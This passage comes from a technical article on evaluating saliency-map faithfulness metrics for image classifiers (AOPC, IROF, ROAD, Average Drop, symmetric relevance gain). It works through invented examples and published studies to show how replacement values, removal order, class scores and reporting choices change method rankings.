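It arises at the second step, the only one at which the maps differ. Write $v$ for the confidence when only the named regions are visible. In MoRF order, P leaves the body and Q leaves the leash, and the lower confidence is better. In LeRF order, P leaves the head and the leash, and Q leaves the head and the body, and the higher confidence is better. The two comparisons are

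$$v(B) - v(C) = 0.55 - 0.10 = 0.45, \qquad v(AB) - v(AC) = 0.80 - 0.85 = -0.05$$

A positive difference favours Q and a negative one favours P. If every region added a fixed amount of confidence, the head would add the same amount to both terms on the right. The two differences would then be equal, so the orders would always favour the same map.

For any number of regions, if contributions are additive and the test removes the whole image, a map's AOPC in MoRF order and its AOPC in LeRF order add up to the total loss of confidence, so one score determines the other. In the example the total loss is 0.88, but the two scores add up to 0.688 for P and 0.788 for Q. The shortfall shows that the regions partly replace one another.

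A disagreement between MoRF and LeRF therefore does not prove that there is a masking artefact. When Rong and colleagues filled the removed pixels with the mean colour, the two rankings were unrelated on CIFAR-10. That alone could reflect how the classifier combines evidence, but the rankings agreed better when the researchers changed only the filling, which is stronger evidence of an artefact. The remaining disagreement may be partly genuine. The researchers note that a method might be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels, which mainly helps it in LeRF order.

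ROAD's last two columns also show that accuracy is a coarse measure. With the threshold of 0.5 for "dog", the gap between 0.55 and 0.10 in MoRF order counts as one wrong answer, and so would a gap between 0.51 and 0.49.

Even that one difference depends on the other classes. With 1,000 classes, a confidence of 0.10 can still be the highest if the remaining 0.90 is spread thinly. The predicted class would then stay "dog" for Q as well, and the maps would tie in both orders. Gevaert and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a removal hardly changes confidence in the original class but raises another class above it.

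Minimal subset deletion also uses only the predicted class, but it counts how many of the top-rated pixels must be deleted before that class changes. With the threshold of 0.5, P needs three regions and Q needs two, so Q scores better. The insertion version counts how many regions must be inserted to restore the class. Both maps need only the head for this, so they tie.

### Changing the values without changing the order

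Taking the square root of a map with values between 0 and 1 raises every value except 0 and 1, without changing the order of the pixels. A weight of 0.25 becomes 0.5, then 0.71 and 0.84 with further square roots. If the map has no zeros, repeated square roots bring it closer to 1 everywhere, so its explanation map approaches the original image and its Average Drop approaches 0%. The score usually improves along the way.

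ROAD gives exactly the same result before and after, and so does AOPC if the map supplies one value for each region. If the program instead averages a region's pixels to get its value, AOPC can change in the same way as IROF.

IROF can change because averages do not always keep their order under a square root. Suppose half the pixels in one segment have the value 0.81 and the other half 0.01, while every pixel in a second segment has the value 0.36:

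| | Average before | Average after the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 (0.81 and 0.01) | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Segment 2 (0.36 throughout) | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Taking the square root makes IROF remove segment 2 before segment 1 instead of after it. If segment 1 is the dog's body, segment 2 is the leash, and the head still ranks highest, the square root turns map Q into map P. The IROF score falls from 0.613 to 0.513, although the ranking of individual pixels has not changed.

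Multiplying all saliency values by the same positive number does not change any of the four scores, as long as Average Drop first rescales the map to between 0 and 1. But the usual saliency methods do not otherwise determine how the values should be spaced. Average Drop keeps half of a pixel's brightness when its Grad-CAM value is 0.5, although the value does not mean that half should be kept.

Using only the order of the values also has drawbacks. A map that rates the head 0.53, the body 0.52, the leash 0.51 and the sky 0.50 gets the same AOPC as one that rates them 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. Drawn on a scale from 0 to 1, the first map would look almost uniform, and a viewer would learn very little from it. The order is also undefined for pixels with equal values. The ReLU in Grad-CAM sets many pixels to exactly 0, and LeRF begins with these, so their order depends on how the program breaks ties,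 for instance row by row from the top.

Sensitivity-n, which Gevaert and colleagues also tested, uses the map's values directly instead of converting them to brightness. It removes random sets of $n$ pixels and calculates the correlation between the sum of their values and the change in the output. A map scores well if its values are roughly proportional to the pixels' contributions. The metric therefore suits a classifier with additive contributions better than one in which the contribution of one part of the image, such as a leash, depends on another, such as the dog's head.

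### Two copies of the object

The examples below use invented confidences and a neutral replacement value, except where a result comes from a named experiment. The invented examples show what follows from the metrics' definitions, but not how often it happens.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on a lawn. The model's confidence in "dog" is 0.90 with both dogs visible, 0.85 with only one and 0.02 with neither, and the lawn has no effect. One saliency map ranks the left dog first, then the lawn and the right dog, and highlights only the left dog. A second map ranks both dogs above the lawn and highlights both.

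| Map highlights | Average Drop | AOPC | IROF | Mean confidence, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one dog | 5.6% | 0.245 | 0.272 | 0.655 |
| both dogs | 0% | 0.453 | 0.503 | 0.668 |

The map with both dogs scores better in all four columns, but by very different margins. AOPC and IROF nearly double, because the classifier's confidence collapses only when both dogs are removed. The keep tests hardly distinguish the maps, because one dog is nearly enough to maintain that confidence. ROAD in MoRF order separates the maps after two removals, when the classifier still predicts "dog" with the one-dog map but not with the two-dog map, while in LeRF order the maps tie.

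ADCC penalises area, which reverses the result. If each dog covers 20% of the picture and coherency is 100%, the map with one dog scores 90.7% and the map with both scores 81.8%.

Some saliency methods aim to highlight every object of a class, while others aim to keep only enough of the image to preserve the classifier's output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call it a serious issue that Grad-CAM can miss some of the objects when an image contains several of the same class, yet Average Drop, the metric they introduced, gives little credit for finding the others. SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, instead searches for a compact mask that preserves the classifier's output. Its objective penalises the visible area, so with a strong enough penalty it should keep only one of two interchangeable dogs. According to the paper, a pixel can have a large effect on the output even when the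 same information appears elsewhere in the image.

The map that highlights one dog shows what is enough for the prediction, and the map that highlights both shows what must be removed to prevent it, so neither is simply wrong.

### Decisive background

If a classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them, all four metrics can reward a map that marks the water, because none of them compares the map with the object's outline.

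A large background helps a map of the water score well on Average Drop, because the map leaves much of the image bright, but it can lower the map's AOPC score. Samek and colleagues stop after replacing 15.7% of the image, so if the water covers 60%, about three-quarters of it is still in place when the test ends.

Suppose hiding all the water lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.20, but hiding a quarter of it changes nothing. Hiding the boat, which covers 15% of the image, lowers confidence to 0.60. With the early cut-off, the map that marks the boat has the higher AOPC, even though the classifier relies more on the water. Running the test to the end would include the effect of hiding all the water. Samek and colleagues also point out that the evidence for a class need not have a location, because an image's overall statistics can be enough. A ranking of regions cannot do well in that case.

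When ROAD removes part of the water, it fills the gap with a smooth patch of water colour, so much of the evidence remains if the classifier relies on colour more than on waves. IROF's mean colour removes that evidence more reliably, except where the background is already about that colour. Gevaert and colleagues give this exception as the main disadvantage of using the mean colour.

Evidence can also lie in an empty part of the image, such as the gap on the left of a 3 that distinguishes it from an 8. Suppose the digit is white on black and black pixels reach the classifier as 0. Average Drop multiplies the pixels by the saliency map, so the gap stays 0 in the explanation map whether or not the saliency map marks it. ROAD fills the gap mostly with black from its surroundings, plus a little noise. IROF fills it with the mean colour, which for such digits is a dark grey that only faintly resembles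 a stroke. AOPC fills it with random colours, which are clearly visible, so AOPC is the most likely of the four to reward a map that marks the gap.

### A tiny decisive detail

Suppose a classifier identifies a species of bird by its eye, which covers 5 by 5 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. A saliency map that marks only those 25 pixels is as precise as possible, but it turns 99.95% of the explanation map black. The classifier will probably no longer recognise a bird, so Average Drop penalises the saliency map heavily. A broad saliency map that covers the whole bird keeps the eye and its context visible and scores much better.

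AOPC rewards precision here. Suppose the eye lies within one square, hiding that square lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.30, and nothing else in the first 100 squares matters. The AOPC is then 0.594 if the map ranks this square first, 0.570 if fifth, and 0.297 if 51st.

A ROAD score does not depend on the order of the pixels removed before the first measurement. If that measurement comes after 10% of the pixels (5,018) are removed, a map that ranks the eye's 25 pixels at the very top gets no more credit for them than one that ranks them just inside the first 5,018. Measuring at smaller shares, such as 0.1% and 1%, would help distinguish such maps.

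IROF may miss the eye, because averaging within a segment dilutes such small details.

Experiments support this only in part. In the ImageNet comparison by Gevaert and colleagues, DeepSHAP, which produces fine maps, clearly beat Grad-CAM on minimal subset deletion. This fits the idea that fine maps are better at finding a few decisive pixels. However, scattered holes may also change the prediction by confusing the classifier. DeepSHAP also won on IROF, even though the averaging should have put it at a disadvantage.

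### Evidence against the class

A cat next to a dog can lower a classifier's confidence in "dog". Suppose confidence is 0.60 for the whole picture, 0.90 whenever the dog is visible without the cat, and 0.02 whenever the dog is hidden. The background has no effect. The table compares three rankings. For Average Drop, the map that ranks the cat last leaves only the dog visible, and the other two leave both animals visible.

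| Ranking | Average Drop | AOPC | IROF | Mean confidence, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, background, cat | 0% | 0.435 | 0.725 | 0.605 |
| dog, cat, background | 0% | 0.435 | 0.725 | 0.530 |
| cat, dog, background | 0% | 0.215 | 0.358 | 0.310 |

Average Drop gives all three maps the same score. Showing only the dog raises confidence from 0.60 to 0.90, but the metric counts a rise as 0, the same as no change. Increase in Confidence and Average Gain would both reward the map that leaves out the cat.

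AOPC and IROF penalise a map that puts the cat first, because removing the cat raises confidence and gives a negative loss. They do not distinguish the other two rankings, since confidence reaches its minimum once the dog is removed. Only the LeRF curve rewards a map for putting the cat last. ROAD measures accuracy, so it rewards this only on images where the cat made the classifier give the wrong answer. In this example the classifier answers "dog" from the start, and the first two rankings tie in both removal orders.

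IROF can penalise a correct signed map. If a map correctly gives the dog 0.8, the background 0 and the cat −0.9, averaging absolute values ranks the cat first, and the map gets the lowest score in the table. Rieger and Hansen avoided this by keeping only positive values, but the cat and the background then tie at 0, so the map no longer shows that the cat counts against the dog.

Samek and colleagues suggest that signed scores helped LRP beat deconvolution on AOPC. LRP separates evidence for a class from evidence against it, while deconvolution discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the two methods also scale the signals differently.

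### A map that covers everything

A map with the value 1 everywhere has an Average Drop of 0%, and Fake-CAM exploits this weakness. The problem affects keep tests in general. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) proves that the whole input, used as an explanation, always passes a sufficiency test based on deletion. It passes even in a case where no explanation meets the paper's stricter definition of sufficiency, which covers more than reduced versions of the same input.

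Such a map gives the other three metrics no order in which to remove regions. If ties are broken at random, its expected scores in the four-region example are those of a random order: 0.362 on AOPC, 0.402 on IROF and a mean LeRF confidence of 0.538. P and Q both score better, just as the real methods beat Fake-CAM on deletion in the tests by Poppi and colleagues. The map scores worse because it has no order, not because of its size. Very slight differences in brightness would give an almost uniform map an order, which could score well.

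Samek and colleagues want a map to highlight only the relevant parts of an image, and they check this separately from AOPC by measuring the size of the compressed heatmap files. On ImageNet, the PNG files averaged 154 kilobytes for LRP, 164 for deconvolution and 177 for sensitivity maps. File size is a useful measure of noise, but it would not detect a map that highlights the whole image evenly, since a uniform image compresses to a very small file.

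*SUNY* (2023) instead divides by the size of the map in both a removal test and a keep test. With $M$ for the map, $|M|$ for its size and $p$ for confidence, the scores for necessity and sufficiency are

$$N = \frac{p(I) - p(I \circ (1-M))}{p(I)\,|M|}, \qquad S = \frac{p(I \circ M)}{p(I)\,|M|}$$

Higher is better for both. If size means the share of the image and each region covers a quarter, the four-region example gives the following scores:

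| Regions marked | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A (P and Q) | 0.89 | 3.11 |
| A and C (P) | 0.78 | 1.89 |
| A and B (Q) | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| A, B and C (P and Q) | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| all four | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The map that covers everything no longer scores highest, but sufficiency now rises as the map shrinks. A map that marks a patch of sky covering 1% of the image would score 0.02/(0.90 × 0.01) = 2.22, higher than the score for the top two regions of either P or Q. Its necessity score is 0 because hiding the patch changes nothing, so only a reader who checks both scores would notice the error.

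## How far the metrics agree, and which settings change the ranking

Researchers can check whether a metric is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, even when there are no known correct maps to compare with. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) distinguishes this from validity, which means that a metric measures what it is supposed to. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

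### Reliability tests from psychology

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. They use a metric to rank the saliency methods on each image, then compare the rankings as if each came from a different examiner. The metric is consistent if the rankings are all the same.

The study tested only one of the four metrics compared here, AOPC, in both orders of removal. It used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy, and four saliency methods: sensitivity maps, DeepSHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (which gives pixels only positive values) and gradient times input (which multiplies each pixel by its gradient). A Sobel edge detector served as a baseline. Up to 100 single pixels were removed from each image, about 10% of the total.

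Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the examiners agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than random ones. These are the values for the four saliency methods, without the edge detector:

| Order and pixels removed | Mean colour | Random colours |
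|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often regard alpha values below 0.65 as unreliable. Including the edge detector raised the highest alpha from 0.37 to 0.48, because the detector ranked low on most images in MoRF order. Alpha therefore depends on which methods are compared, and adding an obviously poor one makes a metric look more reliable.

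Even a perfect metric would rank two methods inconsistently across images, and so have a low alpha, if one method explained some images better and the other explained the rest better. The average scores were also very precise because they covered 10,000 images. AOPC can therefore show which method is better on average under given settings, even if it can't predict which will be better on the next image.

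But the averages changed with the settings. In MoRF order, gradient times input came first when pixels were replaced with the mean colour, and DeepSHAP came first when they were replaced with random colours. In LeRF order, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector did well because it gives flat areas the lowest scores, and replacing those with the mean colour removes little information.

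Their other explanation is that gradient times input and DeepSHAP give negative values to evidence against the class. LeRF order removes that evidence first, which should raise confidence, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its confidence had almost no room to rise. Both methods did worse than random order overall in LeRF, but better than random on the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8.

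Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the MoRF and LeRF scores across images. The correlation ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP, and they take this variation as a sign that the two orders do not measure the same thing. A high AOPC is good in MoRF order and bad in LeRF order, so a positive correlation means that images with good scores in one order tend to have bad scores in the other. This is probably because the model's confidence drops easily on some images, whichever pixels are perturbed. For DeepSHAP, much of the variation in AOPC between images probably reflects this fragility rather than the quality of the maps.

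### Correlated scores can still give opposite rankings

Gevaert and colleagues extended these tests to 14 saliency methods and eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images per dataset. Their metrics include IROF and a version of deletion that stops after 15% of the pixels, which makes it closely related to AOPC. They did not test Average Drop or ROAD.

Most pairs of different metrics correlated weakly. Versions of the same metric that differed only in the replacement value correlated much better, as these results for ImageNet show:

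| Metric | Constant and blur | Constant and random | Blur and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, MoRF | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, LeRF | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| IROF, MoRF | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| IROF, LeRF | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Insertion, most relevant first | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that different replacement values mostly provide redundant information, and recommend choosing the most sensible one in advance. Tomsett and colleagues, however, found that the replacement value changed which saliency method ranked first. These findings can both be true, because Gevaert and colleagues' correlations compare scores across images for one saliency method at a time, not across methods.

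Suppose two metrics score methods M1 and M2 on three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1, M1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Metric 1, M2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Metric 2, M1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Metric 2, M2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For each method, the two metrics correlate perfectly across the images, yet on every image metric 1 ranks M2 higher and metric 2 ranks M1 higher. Gevaert and colleagues also recommend saving computation by using only MoRF or only LeRF because the two correlate strongly, but that correlation doesn't guarantee that they rank methods the same way.

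Their evidence on IROF is mixed. The conclusions list it among the metrics that correlate weakly with others, but in a pilot study on 64 ImageNet images it correlated so strongly with deletion that they dropped deletion and kept IROF. They had already discarded every metric with an alpha below 0.3. This filter removes noisy metrics but can't detect a consistent bias, so a metric that always gave higher scores to maps with sharp edges would pass easily.

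Rankings also change with the dataset. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images under most metrics. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of images under almost all metrics.

Newer comparisons cover more of the four metrics. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) introduces the LATEC benchmark, which includes IROF, ROAD and AOPC (under the name region perturbation) but not Average Drop. Klotz and colleagues measured IROF's reliability on aerial images as part of an analysis of ten metrics, including some for robustness and complexity. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that the rankings from ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually disagree, and attributes this partly to the metrics.

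Papers that propose new saliency methods often report several metrics. *There is More to Attention* (2025), on vision transformers, uses Average Drop, insertion and deletion. *Learn to Rank* (2026) adds ROAD in its supplement to check whether its results merely reflect what the method was optimised for. This check is worthwhile, but because the metrics are related, doing well on several of them is not the same as passing several independent tests.

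### Forty ways to remove pixels

The most systematic study of settings comes from Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They ran MoRF and LeRF tests on 100 ImageNet images with 40 combinations of settings:

- four numbers of segments: 25, 100, 500 and 5,000
- five replacement values: the mean colour, a colour from the same image, pieces of random training images, a simple estimate from surrounding pixels, and content painted by a diffusion model
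- two versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture but different training

The tests covered LRP, Integrated Gradients, sensitivity maps and some variants, along with a random order. They produced 17 different rankings in MoRF order and 23 in LeRF order. These are the rankings of three of the methods with two of the replacement values:

| Place | Training images, MoRF | Training images, LeRF | Diffusion, MoRF | Diffusion, LeRF |
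|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Sensitivity map | Sensitivity map | LRP |
| 3 | Sensitivity map | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Sensitivity map |

Changing only the replacement value moves Integrated Gradients from first to last in the ranking under MoRF order, and from last to first under LeRF order.

To find out which settings matter most, Blücher and colleagues measured the classifier's mean confidence in the original class while removing image segments in random order. They call this the R-OMS score (reference-out-of-model-scope), which equals the random baseline. A high score means that the classifier can still use what is left of the image. The replacement value caused the most variation in this score, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of segments, 0.055 for the classifier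 and 0.037 for the shape of the segments.

The diffusion model gave the highest scores. Pieces of other photographs gave low scores because they did not match the rest of the picture, even though every pixel came from a real image. Plain colours worked better with large segments, while fillings based on the surroundings worked better with small ones.

A high R-OMS score can be misleading, because a filling that put the original pixels back would get the highest possible score without removing anything. A diffusion model given a dog's body may likewise fill in a new head. Some evidence suggests that this isn't the main reason for the diffusion model's good result. When Blücher and colleagues had a vision transformer ignore the hidden segments, so that nothing could be restored, it behaved much as it did with the diffusion filling.

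### Symmetric relevance gain

Their remedy is to measure how far each curve lies from the random one and add the two distances. With $M$, $L$ and $R$ for the mean confidence over the MoRF, LeRF and random curves, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is

$$\text{SRG} = \underbrace{(R - M)}_{\text{MoRF gain}} + \underbrace{(L - R)}_{\text{LeRF gain}} = L - M$$

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the MoRF gain can't exceed $R$ and the LeRF gain can't exceed $1-R$. If the replacement value damages every prediction, $R$ is low and the MoRF test has little room to separate good maps from bad ones. The LeRF test has the same problem when the missing parts barely affect the classifier's output, because $R$ is then high. The two limits add up to 1, so the maximum SRG does not depend on the replacement value.

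In the four-region example, $R$ is 0.538:

| Map | MoRF gain | LeRF gain | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.538 − 0.438 = 0.100 | 0.674 − 0.538 = 0.136 | 0.236 |
| Q | 0.538 − 0.348 = 0.190 | 0.664 − 0.538 = 0.126 | 0.316 |

These are the ABPC values from the AOPC calculation, because both measures give the area between the two curves. Blücher and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and add that later work did not adopt the older measure.

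With SRG, the 40 combinations produced only 7 rankings, which disagreed about neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. Across all combinations, the variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF gain and 0.0128 for the LeRF gain.

SRG is therefore much less sensitive to these settings, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Ranking the methods alphabetically, for example, would give the same result in all 40 cases. The study did not include class activation maps, which produce large connected holes when pixels are removed and may behave differently.

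SRG also does not remove the advantage of methods that use the test's own procedure. Blücher and colleagues tested Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a region over all possible orders. Computing them also involves removing regions, so it requires a replacement value. With 25 segments, Shapley values scored 0.47 when they used the same filling as the test and 0.40 when they used the mean colour. This drop of 0.07 is larger than the remaining lead over LRP, which scored 0.35.

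### Is disagreement an error?

SRG is based on the premise that disagreement between rankings is a measurement fault. Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of it is not. They argue that when two metrics are rank-non-equivalent, meaning they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, the choice between the metrics must be justified by how the explanation will be used.

They write a broad class of faithfulness metrics in one form:

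$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's score for the output being explained. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ the metric compares with the original, $\ell$ measures the model's response to each, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines these measurements. For AOPC, the altered inputs are the images without the top region, without the top two, and so on, $\ell$ is the drop in score, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the average. IROF has the same form apart from its division by the original confidence, but it uses different regions and a different replacement value.

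Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement. People may have different concepts of faithfulness, they may share the concept but differ on what an explanation means, or they may agree on the meaning but measure inaccurately. They attribute most of the disagreement to the second source. A saliency map that highlights a dog's head could mean that the prediction depends on the head, or that the head is enough for it. The map doesn't show which meaning is intended, and its accuracy can't be judged until someone specifies one. This argument is strong because it holds even when masking works perfectly, as in the four-region example.

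Their main case comes from lending. A US lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting only the credit use figure would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the credit use figure was wrong, the letter would not prompt the applicant to check it.

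Splitting the joint effect makes more sense if the letter is meant to show how responsibility is divided than if it is meant to help people find errors. Shanklin and colleagues don't claim that single corrections are always the better guide. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so single corrections would give neither factor any credit.

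The best argument for the opposing view is that many settings have nothing to do with how a saliency map will be used. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on a dog's head has no reason to prefer filling the removed regions with pieces of random photographs over filling them with a diffusion model, yet that choice moved Integrated Gradients from first to last. Rong and colleagues, who designed ROAD in response to such conflicts, also found that changing the filling alone could make rankings agree better. Reducing this kind of disagreement helps users whatever they need the map for.

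The choice between a keep test and a removal test depends mostly on purpose. A developer who suspects that a watermark drives the predictions needs to remove it, while someone looking for the smallest crop that the classifier still recognises needs a keep test. The replacement value is mostly a source of error, although Shanklin and colleagues leave open that it may sometimes be a real choice. It clearly is in lending, where comparing an applicant with someone who barely qualified can give different reasons from comparing them with an ideal customer.

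SRG combines both kinds of disagreement in one number. In the four-region example, it ranks Q above P but doesn't show that P does slightly better in LeRF order. Reporting the two gains separately shows this and requires no extra computation.

### Replacement values and missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for the distortion that masking causes. When they blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions became concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a vision transformer that ignored the hidden patches, predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes.

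The test of LIME against random maps also included LIME maps made for other networks. On ResNet-50, maps made for a copy trained from a different random start, and even maps made for the transformer, changed the prediction about as often as ResNet-50's own maps. On the transformer, its own maps had the most effect, followed by maps made for a retrained copy, while maps made for ResNet-50 had little effect. A removal test with black patches on ResNet-50 therefore couldn't even distinguish maps made for that network from maps made for another.

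The bias also affects the maps. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight different mask colours, and the top regions for any two colours overlapped barely more than those of random maps. A paper that uses LIME therefore has to state both the colour used to make the maps and the colour used to test them.

Training can reduce the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing at random, its predictions changed much less often under masking. Blücher and colleagues similarly found that a ResNet-50 trained with heavily altered images stayed confident when mean-coloured patches covered much of the picture, while the standard version did not. Identifying a classifier therefore requires describing its training as well as naming its architecture.

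*Learn to Rank* averages Average Drop over three replacements (black, the mean colour and blur), so the score depends less on any one of them. But the average can hide disagreement between the replacements. A method with drops of 10%, 40% and 40% gets the same average as one with 30% each time, although it is much better with black and worse with the other two. Publishing the three drops next to the average would reveal this.

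### Class scores, confidence and the choice of class

Gevaert and colleagues measured the class score before the softmax, and Tomsett and colleagues measured confidence. This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, dog and cat, and gives an image a score of 6 for dog and 0 for cat. The table shows the effect of removing either of two regions.

| Region removed | Dog score | Cat score | Loss of dog score | Confidence in "dog" | Loss of confidence |
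|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 | – | 0.998 | – |
| X | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.016 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.498 |

Region X contains more evidence for a dog than region Y, which mainly contains evidence against a cat. Evidence against a cat affects the confidence but not the dog score. A map that ranks X first therefore does better if the test uses the class score, and a map that ranks Y first does better if it uses confidence. The class score is suitable for finding evidence for a dog, while confidence is suitable for explaining why the classifier chose dog over cat.

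Confidence also depends on calibration, meaning how well a classifier's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Scores of 4 and 2 give a confidence of 0.88. Halving both scores lowers it to 0.73. This would change AOPC based on confidence but not ROAD, because halving the scores never changes which class comes first. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that insertion and deletion curves from differently calibrated networks are not directly comparable, and normalises the areas under them.

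On misclassified images, Average Drop also depends on whether the test uses the score of the predicted class or the correct class. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 for the predicted class counts as a 5.6% drop, while a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 for the correct class counts as 50%.

### Scaling the map

Average Drop also depends on whether the program applies a ReLU before scaling the CAM, because the CAM's values set the brightness of the explanation map. Suppose the weighted sum of feature maps ranges from −2 to 4, and the background has the value 0. With a ReLU first, the range becomes 0 to 4 and the background turns black. Without it, scaling to between 0 and 1 leaves the background at 2/6, or a third, of its brightness. Omitting the ReLU would probably lower Average Drop because it hides less of the image.

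The ReLU affects AOPC, IROF and ROAD only through the ties it creates and the averages it changes.

### Steps, segments and sample size

Tomsett and colleagues found that every alpha rose as they removed more pixels. When they replaced pixels with the mean colour in MoRF order, alpha almost doubled between 20 and 100 steps. A score based on very few steps therefore gives a less consistent ranking, at least on such small images. Removing more pixels also makes the images less natural, which is why Gevaert and colleagues stopped at 15%.

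The number of segments an image is divided into also affects the ranking. Blücher and colleagues correlated each setting with how closely a ranking matched the most frequent one. In MoRF order, the correlation was 0.57 for both the number of segments and the replacement value, and 0.23 for the classifier. The replacement value's correlation is probably too high, because replacement values have no natural order and the researchers used whichever order gave the highest correlation.

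When a metric is averaged over too few images, small differences between methods can be due to chance. An image's drop lies between 0% and 100%, so its standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points, and the standard error of an average over $N$ images is at most about $50/\sqrt{N}$. That is 5 points for 100 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.2 for 50,000. Comparing two methods on the same images is usually more precise, because difficult images lower both scores.

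Gevaert and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for such comparisons, which uses the differences on individual images and does not assume that they are normally distributed. They also report the share of images on which one method beats the other, much like Win %. A method can have a far better average and still win on only slightly more than half of the images, in which case a method that needs less computation may be good enough.

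### Choosing settings after seeing the results

In Blücher and colleagues' table of three saliency methods, LRP and Integrated Gradients each come first in two of the four columns, so a paper could present either as the winner by reporting a single column. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone could promote any method by picking the settings under which it does best. That is slightly too strong, because the sensitivity map doesn't come first in any column. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) also refers to this danger in its title.

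Researchers can choose settings that favour a new method without intending to mislead. Suppose the new method is exactly as good as an old one, and each combination of settings is equally likely to favour either. A researcher who tries five independent combinations has a 97% chance of finding at least one that favours the new method ($1 - 0.5^5$). Real combinations are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 50% unless their results are almost identical. Fixing the settings before the first run prevents this. Researchers who did not fix them in advance should report every combination they tried.

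### Two scores for Grad-CAM on VGG-16

On ImageNet with VGG-16, Grad-CAM has an Average Drop of 46.56% in the Grad-CAM++ paper and 66.42% in the Fake-CAM paper. Chance can't explain a gap of almost 20 points, even between samples of only 1,000 images. Using the predicted class in one paper and the labelled class in the other probably doesn't explain it either. If that were the only difference and VGG-16 misclassified 30% of the images, the drop on those images would have to differ by 66 points on average.

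The Average Drop for Grad-CAM++ moved in the other direction, from 36.84% to 32.88%. A difference that made the test harder for every map, such as a more disruptive replacement value, would normally have raised this score too. The cause is more likely a difference in how the two papers computed or scaled the Grad-CAM maps. In the Fake-CAM paper, these maps had an average value of only 16%, so they left the images very dark. Lucas and colleagues found that taking gradients after the softmax can produce such dark maps, but the published figures don't show whether that happened here.

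To make such a score reproducible, a paper would need to give at least the following details:

| Setting | Example of a complete description |
|---|---|
| Classifier | VGG-16, with the source and version of its weights |
| Images | all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with the method of resizing and cropping |
| Output | confidence in the predicted class |
| Saliency map | Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, gradients of the score before the softmax, ReLU applied |
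| Scaling | minimum set to 0 and maximum to 1 for each image, then bilinear enlargement |
| Masking | every pixel multiplied by its map value before subtraction of the mean colour, so that 0 gives black |
| Formula | rises count as 0, division by the original confidence, average over all images |
| Direction and precision | lower is better, with the standard error |

A lower area under the MoRF curve is better, but even careful papers can get this wrong. One equation by Blücher and colleagues marks a higher area as better, although their figure gives the correct direction.

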